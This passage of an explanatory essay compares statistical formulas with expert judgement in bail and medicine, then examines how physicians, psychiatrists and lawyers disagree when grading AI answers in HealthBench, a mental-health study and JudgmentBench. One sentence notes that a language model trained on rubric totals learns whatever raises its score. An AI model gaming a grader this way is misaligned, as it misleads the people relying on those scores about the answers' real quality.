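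These formulas also depend on each fact pointing in the same direction regardless of the other facts. The 24-year-old with chest discomfort in the previous section is a mild exception, because his normal work-ups stop being reassuring if the pain is new. With a few exceptions like this, a simple formula can still predict better than a doctor on average.

Dawes's admissions example is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The faculty could only rate students whom the committee had admitted. If the committee had correctly turned away a hundred hopeless applicants, none of those decisions would have counted in its favour. The correlation of 0.19 between the committee's ratings and the faculty's also came from just 23 students. The biopsy study doesn't have this selection problem, because the researchers knew how long every patient lived.

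### The New York bail study

The same gap in the data affects any comparison of a formula with the people whose decisions produced the records. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) took this gap more seriously than most earlier work.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013, which included 758,027 defendants who had faced this decision. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to return to court. According to the 2017 working-paper version of the study, the researchers trained an algorithm on about 444,000 of these cases and tested it on another 111,000. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up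 the predictions of many small flowcharts, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates, but not race.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

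An algorithm can't be fully compared with a judge, because we see how people behave on release only if the judge released them. Suppose two groups of young men have identical records, and the judge releases only those whose families have come to court. Of these, 10% later miss a court date. An algorithm that sees only the records will predict 10% for the others too, although 40% of them might have missed one if released. Nobody can check, because they were in jail. This is called the selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve.

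If the algorithm would jail somebody whom the judge released, the records show what that person did. Outcomes are missing only when the algorithm would release somebody whom the judge jailed, so the researchers began with a test that didn't require releasing anybody the judge had jailed.

Courts in New York assign cases to judges largely by who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. A strict judge ought to jail the people a lenient judge would jail, and then the riskiest of the rest. One study divided judges into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the extra people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and reduced missed court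 dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, an increase of 6.3 points would have achieved the same reduction.

To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants, so they assumed that each would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could also reduce other kinds of crime, including violent crime, and achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

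The assumption could be wrong in the way the example of the families suggests, but the researchers tried fairly extreme versions of that error and still found gains. They also repeated Dawes's method by training a second algorithm to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, and it outperformed the judges themselves. Information that the judges saw in the courtroom but that wasn't in the records seems to have made their decisions worse on average. Still, the 24.7% and 41.9% figures come from a simulation, and the algorithm wasn't used to release any defendants.

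Logistic regression, a more ordinary statistical method, also beat the judges, but the gain from the more elaborate algorithm was about 25% larger. *Psychological AI* describes an even simpler approach to the same problem, similar to Dawes's, which selects a few facts, fits weights to them and then rounds the weights.

### Which professional tasks are like bail?

Bail decisions suit a formula unusually well. Courts record whether released defendants come back, there are hundreds of thousands of similar cases, and the law specifies the one thing the judge should predict.

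Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail rather than sentencing partly for this last reason. A formula can predict whether a convicted person will reoffend, but a judge passing sentence also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. Predicting reoffending better than the judge therefore doesn't show that the formula would choose better sentences. *Judging facts, judging norms* adds that people label the same material differently when asked about the facts than when asked whether somebody broke a rule, so a model trained on factual labels can wrongly judge whether a rule was broken.

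Predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days is a lot like the prediction a judge makes when deciding bail. Hospitals discharge many patients and record most of those who return, although they may miss patients who die at home or go to a different hospital. A doctor's hunch about readmission deserves no special weight, and developers would do better to train models on the outcomes than on doctors' ratings.

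Even so, a decision can require more than a prediction. Jail stops a defendant from fleeing, so the judge only needs to know how likely that is. But if a hospital can pay for 50 home visits by a nurse, the 50 patients most likely to be readmitted may not be the ones a visit would help. Some may be so ill that they will be readmitted whatever the nurse does. To choose patients well, the hospital needs evidence about the effect of a visit, ideally from a trial.

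Advice about treatment has no single agreed aim. Suppose that with treatment A, 70 patients in 100 are alive after five years, but 40 have lasting numbness in their hands. With treatment B, 62 are alive and 5 have numb hands. Formulas may well predict these figures better than any doctor. Treatment A saves 8 more lives per 100 patients and causes 35 more cases of numbness, so on a simple reckoning it is better for anyone who thinks numbness is less than 8/35, or about 23%, as bad as death. Most people would probably choose A. A surgeon or an 80-year-old violinist might not, and a database of other patients doesn't record how bad this particular patient thinks numbness is compared with death.

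Dawes's answer to conflicting aims was to separate the facts from the values. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, but opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that everybody accepted.

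This is a good way to organise an argument, and doctors could use it to keep their predictions apart from their patients' preferences. But Denver didn't have to give up one aim for another, because the chosen bullet happened to be both better than the old one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people. The equal weights also weren't neutral. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the formula effectively counted harm twice. Unlike Denver's choice, the choice between treatments A and B requires a trade-off, because each is better on one aim and worse on the other.

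Judging a legal brief is even harder because, although courts record who won, the result depends heavily on the facts, the law and the other side's lawyers. Suppose an excellent brief raises the chance of winning a weak case from 10% to 25%, while a careless brief lowers the chance of winning a strong case from 90% to 70%. A grader trained on wins would learn to score the careless brief higher. It might also reward a brief that won by misdescribing a precedent, which lawyers have a duty not to do. Selective labels are a problem here too, since many disputes settle without a ruling on the brief.

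Dawes would probably suggest a crude formula here too. He argued that when nobody can measure the outcome, experts can still list the qualities that matter, score each one and add up the scores. The total may be more consistent than an overall impression, but without a measurable outcome such as survival or court appearances, nobody can check whether it tracks quality. Training a language model on the total makes this problem worse. Biopsies don't change in response to a formula, but the model will learn whatever raises its total, as happened with the medical rubrics in the first section.

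### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to appear in it, but anyone can see that this one makes the trip unlikely. A medical example is the hospice patient with chest pain who has refused further hospital treatment.

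Experts tend to treat too many cases as exceptions to the formula. If a formula is right in 80% of yes/no decisions, and a doctor overrules it in 100 cases picked no better than at random, she corrects about 20 mistakes and introduces about 80. To break even, she has to find cases where the formula is wrong half the time. Dawes recalled that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better overall.

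Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) measured the effect of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation but make the final decision. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge might overrule the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

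Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

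Judges have little chance to learn from such mistakes. Lin, who worked on a study of how well people predict reoffending, told Yale Scientific that judges usually never find out what a defendant went on to do, and that when they do, it may take two years.

The evidence on doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from treatment guidelines. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know something the guidelines leave out. In a 2023 experiment, seeing an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

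A more recent court study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), compared judges alone, judges with an algorithm and the algorithm alone, using a trial that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate and, in contrast to the New York results, replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The score was a general-purpose tool, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had trained their algorithm on hundreds of thousands of local cases, which may explain some of the difference. A court that discouraged overrides because of the New York results, without first testing its own algorithm against its own judges, could therefore make its decisions worse.

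## Do experts agree on what a good answer is?

When no recorded outcome can show whether medical advice or a legal draft was good, developers have to rely on experts' opinions. If two experts disagree, developers have to choose one opinion or combine them before training starts.

### What HealthBench asks doctors

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models handle health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations. OpenAI generated some with software and got others from people who were trying to make models fail. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth positive or negative points.

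*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that people wrote and weighted these criteria without explaining why some mattered more than others. That makes it hard to tell whether two rubrics apply the same standard.

A language model does the everyday grading. To check it, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against 34 "consensus criteria", which several doctors had validated and which recur across many conversations. Each case consists of one conversation, one answer and one criterion, and each physician judges only whether the answer meets the criterion. The resulting dataset has 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, used 3,000 of these cases to check its own automated grader.

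### Why the doctors split

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why the physicians split in 22.5% of the cases.

If each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a variance, a measure of how much they differ from one another, of about 0.18. A statistical model can divide this variance by source. If some physicians pass nearly everything and others pass very little, much of the variance will be due to the physician. If some criteria are hard to satisfy whoever is grading, much of it will be due to the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

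Shares of variance can make an effect look smaller than it is, because variance is based on squared differences. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points in the physicians' pass rates. With an average of 76%, a fairly lenient physician would pass about 82% of answers and a fairly strict one about 69%. This gap would matter to a developer who hired only one physician, but it is far too small to explain why physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

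Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole unexplained 81.8% as noise, which overestimates the noise because their model has no term for the individual answer. If two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, they agree completely, but their verdicts still vary from one answer to the next, and that variation falls under "unexplained" in the model.

Their other figures allow a rough correction. By the usual sample formula, two physicians' verdicts have a variance of 0.5 if they split (1 and 0) and zero if they agree. About 22% of pairs split, so disagreement over the same case contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%. The other 40% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree about. The doctors therefore share more of a standard than the 81.8% suggests, although disagreement is still the larger part of the variation.

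Very little of the information available to a developer in advance predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion being graded accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Criteria about asking for more context divided physicians most often (30.0% of cases), and criteria about expressing uncertainty least often (19.2%). No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that call for a value judgement than on factual ones, but the wording explains about 1% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading records, and the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from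 the cases that physician had graded.

Borgohain and Mariathas then trained a model to predict where doctors would disagree, using surface features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Such models are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk of disagreement to a randomly chosen case that split the doctors than to one that didn't. Chance scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The surface features scored 0.58, and a model that used a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.485, no better than chance. An earlier study they mention reached 0.78 in predicting when experts would disagree about diabetic eye disease, so disagreement is sometimes easier to predict. But a developer who wanted to send only the contested chatbot answers to extra doctors couldn't reliably find them by length and wording.

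Missing information was a better clue. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was uncertainty and what kind. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would settle it, as when a parent doesn't give the age of a feverish baby, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer, as with a screening test whose benefits are disputed.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share that split |
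|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are 0.280/0.720 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty (missing information) and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with no uncertainty, so the odds are about 2.55 times as high when information is missing. For irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio is 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.25.

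This is encouraging, because developers can add missing facts to a test conversation but can't settle disputes in medicine.

But the three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences in the criteria, and conversations with missing facts may more often be judged on criteria about asking for context, which physicians tend to disagree on anyway.

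This also doesn't mean that doctors agree about disputed medicine. The physicians were deciding whether a reply met a criterion, not whether a patient should have the screening test. Two doctors on opposite sides of the dispute can both confirm that a reply describes the evidence as unclear.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues studied a narrower field, mental health, and asked more of their raters. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and collected 90 answers each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and comparing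 practice ratings.

The experts agreed poorly on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.269 when all eight were pooled, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers.

The similarity of the answers may have lowered the ICC, at least on the two harm scales. The psychiatrists' average scores on those scales were between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

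To compare topics, Jafari and colleagues measured how far each answer's three ratings lay from their average. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for example, lie an average of 0.67 points from their mean of 4. The mean distance was 0.60 for answers to suicidal users, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations divided the psychiatrists slightly more than those about suicide, although Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the worst. The gap of 0.14 between suicide and ADHD is probably not chance, but it is small on a five-point scale. But seven of the ten answers on which the psychiatrists differed most were about suicide or self-harm, which made up only a fifth of all answers.

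In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt somebody, and usually approved it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and to state clearly what a chatbot can't know.

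When rating boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers because hardly any of them reminded the user that the advice came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. A's average was 3.82 and C's was 2.13. If a developer averages a 4 from A and a 2 from C, the result is a 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly bossy advice, though neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way.

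Jafari and colleagues regard this as principled disagreement, meaning that experts differ because they have coherent but different professional aims. That seems right, but the rubric made the disagreement look worse. To earn a 4, an answer needed both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where warranted, a recommendation of professional care, so psychiatrists had to decide how to score an answer that had only one of them. Separate yes/no questions about the statement and the recommendation would probably have produced close to full agreement. A and C would still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters, but the developer would have known that this was the point in dispute.

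Psychiatrist C gave the highest scores on the harm scales, and on the published rubric high scores mean little harm, so C seems to have found the answers less dangerous than A and B did. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the answers as the most harmful as well as the least adequate, and they take this as a sign of a unified outlook. The scores don't fit that outlook, though a psychiatrist can sensibly be strict about disclaimers and relaxed about harm.

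The study's main limitation is that it had only three raters. Each approach was represented by one person, so we can't tell whether a safety-first rating reflects a school of psychiatry or one psychiatrist's habits. All three trained in the United States. They also explained their approaches after rating, and people can often find good reasons for a judgement they have already made. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat it.

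### Do the two studies conflict?

Borgohain and Mariathas found that it hardly matters which physician does the grading, while Jafari and colleagues found consistent differences between raters. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect these results.

| | Borgohain and Mariathas | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 186 physicians | 3 psychiatrists |
| Raters per case | Usually 2 | Always 3 |
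| Verdict | Met or not met | 1 to 5 |
| Subject of the verdict | 34 criteria that several doctors had validated | 8 broad qualities |

The two papers also use "ICC" for different measures. HealthBench's 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from differences between physicians, so a low figure means that they are about equally strict. The psychiatrists' 0.269 is the share that comes from differences between answers, so a low figure means that they agree poorly. The HealthBench figure closest to the psychiatrists' 0.269 in meaning is the rough 40% calculated above. By this measure, neither group agreed well, and the psychiatrists did somewhat worse.

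The choice of scale probably explains some of that. Two doctors who would score an answer 5 and 3 may both say that it meets a criterion, so a yes-or-no scale hides their difference. Finer scales leave more room to differ. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a test called ER-Reason, in which physicians scoring final diagnoses on a graded scale chose exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

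The number of raters also matters, because one unusual psychiatrist makes up a third of a panel of three but would barely affect the variance among 186 physicians.

The 2.4% covers only general strictness. C rated boundaries 1.69 points lower than A did, but rated severity of harm 0.41 points higher. These differences partly cancel out in an overall average, so a physician with strong and unusual views can look ordinary.

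Borgohain and Mariathas tested for this in passing. When they allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, the share of variance due to the criterion fell by half, while the unexplained share stayed the same. The missing half presumably went to the new term, which would then account for about 8% of the total, more than three times the share for general strictness. So HealthBench probably contains physicians with firm views on particular criteria, as C had on disclaimers.

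### Noise or principle?

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgement into types. Suppose two doctors grade chatbot replies. If one is harsher about everything, the difference is level noise. If one is harsher about reassuring replies and the other about alarming ones, the difference is pattern noise. If a doctor passes a reply on Monday and fails it on Thursday, the difference is occasion noise.

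The book's best-known legal example is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges each sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges all chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. Level noise and pattern noise were about equally large, so unlike the HealthBench physicians, the judges differed a lot in general severity. They were choosing a length of time rather than answering yes or no, which makes differences in severity easier to see. The lawyers who assessed legal drafts for JudgmentBench are a closer parallel to the physicians, because they were judging someone else's work rather than setting a sentence.

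C's low scores for boundaries are part of what a statistician would call pattern noise. The word "noise" implies a mistake, but C could defend those scores. The same pattern can come from a quirk or from a considered view about what chatbots owe their users. Level noise is ambiguous in the same way, since a doctor may be lenient about everything because she thinks most patients have no better source of advice. To tell whether a difference comes from a quirk or a considered view, researchers need something besides one round of scores.

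The most useful check is to show experts the same case twice. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) did this in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, where pathologists read the same breast biopsy slides again at least nine months later. The hardest category was atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia. Different pathologists also disagree with one another. When 115 American pathologists read breast biopsies in a study that CancerNetwork reported, overall agreement was 75.3%, and Borgohain and Mariathas give the figure for atypia as 48%.

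Pathologists contradict themselves on nearly half of such slides, so much of their disagreement with each other about atypia must be occasion noise rather than a difference in their approach to pathology. None of the HealthBench physicians or the three psychiatrists judged the same answer twice, so their occasion noise can't be measured directly. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of their unexplained variance, but they base this on atypia, and there is no particular reason to expect chatbot answers to be as hard to judge consistently as the most difficult biopsies.

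The biopsy research also shows how much an agreement rate depends on which cases are chosen. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later estimate that a panel of experts would confirm 92.3% of biopsy diagnoses but reject most diagnoses of atypia. The overall figure is high because most biopsies are easy to interpret. OpenAI selected the HealthBench conversations partly for their difficulty, so doctors might disagree on fewer than 22.5% of everyday questions.

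Discussion is another way to find out why doctors disagree. If one doctor missed a sentence, a colleague can point it out and the disagreement will end, but it may continue if they have different aims. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes 10 difficult biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had failed to agree. Thirteen specialists from the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed the biopsies, then discussed them at two meetings. Disagreement that lasts through this much discussion is unlikely to come from carelessness. Agreement after a meeting is harder to interpret, because the more junior doctor may have given way. Jafari and colleagues kept their training session short partly for this reason.

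Shared written criteria don't guarantee agreement either. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, lists the symptoms required for each disorder. In its field trials, clinicians separately assessed the same patients. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, gives a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. For major depression, *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives only 0.28. Some of this disagreement may arise because a depressed patient can tell two interviewers different things. Chatbot studies have an advantage here, because every rater reads the same words.

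An experiment could test more directly whether experts' scores follow from principles. Researchers could ask a few dozen psychiatrists to state their priorities before rating any answers, then check whether those priorities predict their scores on new answers. They could also add a sentence to a reply reminding the user that it comes from an AI. If C's scores follow from a principle, C's score for boundaries should rise sharply, while A's should hardly change. Scores that varied regardless of the added sentence would suggest noise.

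Averaging more ratings reduces noise, since random errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't resolve principled disagreement. A larger panel just gives a more precise average of incompatible aims, and that average changes if the developer recruits more psychiatrists like A. Experience may not lead the psychiatrists to agree either. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and a meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found that clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists therefore rarely get clear evidence about whose approach works.

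### When doctors can't improve the answer

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to HealthBench conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working without AI scored lowest. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, physicians could no longer improve on the models' answers, and those from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored at least as well as anything the physicians produced. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that its models "already outperform experts" at writing such responses.

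Newer results support the same conclusion. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on doctors' own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

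These scores are weaker evidence of medical skill than they seem. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and they usually examine the patient and can ask questions. Adding up points also favours thoroughness, as with the rubric for the feverish baby, so a busy doctor's four-sentence reply can score lower than a page and a half even when the short reply would serve the patient better.

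OpenAI has since run a comparison that is less open to this objection. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how one group of physicians wrote answers, again with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians judged them alongside answers from OpenAI's models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. OpenAI was testing its own product and didn't report in its announcement how often panel members disagreed. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that a typical doctor's written answer is no longer a useful upper limit for a chatbot.

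Physicians still set the standard in another sense, because they wrote the criteria and sat on the panel. They may be able to judge an answer they couldn't have written, just as an editor can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. If physicians can't improve a model's answer by rewriting it, their rewrites make poor training examples, but it may still be worth paying them to choose between answers and raise objections.

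Judging may also get harder as the answers improve. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians rarely disagreed about answers that nearly everybody passed, although this is partly true by definition. If almost every answer meets the criteria, developers will no longer be able to use met-or-not-met verdicts to tell which of two good answers is better. Doctors will then have to make finer comparisons, where differences in their priorities are most likely to show.

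## Should experts score against a checklist or choose between two answers?

A developer who has hired experts must decide what to ask them to do. A lawyer, for example, could mark a draft against a rubric or read two drafts and say which is better.

A rubric relies on someone being able to name the parts of a good answer before seeing any answers. A rubric for a merger memo might give two points for explaining what the company may not do before closing, give one for the deadline, and deduct one for an invented citation. The total is a good guide to quality only if the named parts cover most of what matters. Comparative judgement relies on an expert being able to recognise the better of two answers, even if she couldn't have listed what makes it better. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at comparing two things than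 at putting a value on one thing alone. For example, most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without being able to say what either weighs.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section can turn a pile of choices into scores. Suppose lawyers compare drafts of a letter. They prefer A to B in 8 of 12 comparisons, which is odds of 2 to 1, and B to C in 9 of 12, which is odds of 3 to 1. The gap between two drafts' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is 0.69 above B, and B is 1.10 above C. Only the gaps matter, so researchers usually make the scores add up to zero:

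A = 0.83, B = 0.14, C = −0.96

The model also predicts that lawyers will prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two drafts. This means lawyers don't have to compare every pair in a large set of drafts.

The prediction can fail. Suppose the lawyers then compare A and C 12 times and split evenly. No set of scores fits all three results. The best-fitting scores predict that lawyers will choose A over B 53% of the time and A over C 64% of the time, but the actual figures were 67% and 50%. This could happen if A and B differ mainly in clarity while A and C differ mainly in caution, so that the lawyers weigh different things in each pairing. The model still produces three scores, and a developer who looks only at those won't notice the problem.

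### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Testing which format works better is hard because it requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from either. To create one, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to write drafts of different quality. Their dataset, JudgmentBench, came out in May 2026 and is a joint project of Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Harvey supplied the 30 tasks and a rubric for each, written by legal experts.

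Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts. Its instructions listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice thought the resulting differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The researchers generated 50 drafts for each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely read the same one.

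The 51 lawyers who judged the drafts had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
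| Share of single judgements that matched the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the lawyers' pooled order matches the intended one and −1 when it is reversed. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5. The table shows the average over the 30 tasks. For the single judgements, guessing would score 0.5. The researchers converted rubric scores into choices by taking whichever of two drafts the lawyer had scored higher, and counted ties as half.

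Choosing was also quicker. A lawyer could compare three drafts in about 6 minutes but took about 14 minutes to score them. Choosing may not be quicker for larger sets, because ten drafts need only ten scorings (about 47 minutes), while comparing every pair takes 45 choices (about 86 minutes). Comparing only some of the pairs would take less time. However, the scoring times exclude writing the rubric. Each item in *PLawBench* (2026), a collection of practical legal tasks, took experts about three hours to build, including its rubric, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers.

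### How pooling stretches a small difference

The two methods differ much less in single judgements than in rank correlations, which make choices look nearly perfect and rubrics nearly useless. A lawyer's choice between two answers went against the intended order a third of the time, and her rubric scores did so a little under half the time.

Pooling explains most of the contrast. Thirty tasks with three pairs each make 90 pairs, so each pair received 17 choices on average. If each choice independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if the chance is 54.2%. This illustrative calculation isn't from Yang and colleagues, and it treats every pair as equally hard. Still, its results are fairly close to the observed ones, since the pooled choices put 91% of the pairs in the intended order and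 the pooled rubric scores 57%.

Pooling lawyers' judgements removes only the errors they make independently. If a rubric omits the quality that separates two drafts, everyone who applies it faithfully will miss that quality, and adding more lawyers won't help. When lawyers choose between two drafts instead, a bias that most of them share would also survive pooling.

Pooling scores from several experts can work even when they score answers one at a time. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. So the poor result for pooled rubric scores in JudgmentBench probably has more to do with the particular rubrics than with scoring itself.

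A developer who pays for many opinions on each pair, as in a careful test, can expect results like the pooled results. Training sets often have only one opinion per pair, and with choices like these, about a third of the labels in such a set would reverse the intended order.

### Did the lawyers just prefer longer drafts?

The "excellent" drafts were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones, and the higher-level draft was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers weren't simply picking the longer draft, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. A bigger difference in length also didn't make them more likely to choose the higher level. But length could still have decided many close comparisons.

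To test whether length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of them to judge 300 pairs again. The "excellent" draft in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent draft in 70.3% of these pairs. They now chose it in 43.7%, preferring the supposedly weaker draft more often than not.

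A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that goes with everything else (Q). Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length is associated with about 66% of the lawyers' 20.3-point advantage over chance. The true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 94%.

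The model also implies that if the drafts had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time, barely better than the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough, because the 57% comes from 12 lawyers and nobody scored the lengthened drafts against a rubric. But much of the advantage of choices over rubrics may have come from differences in length.

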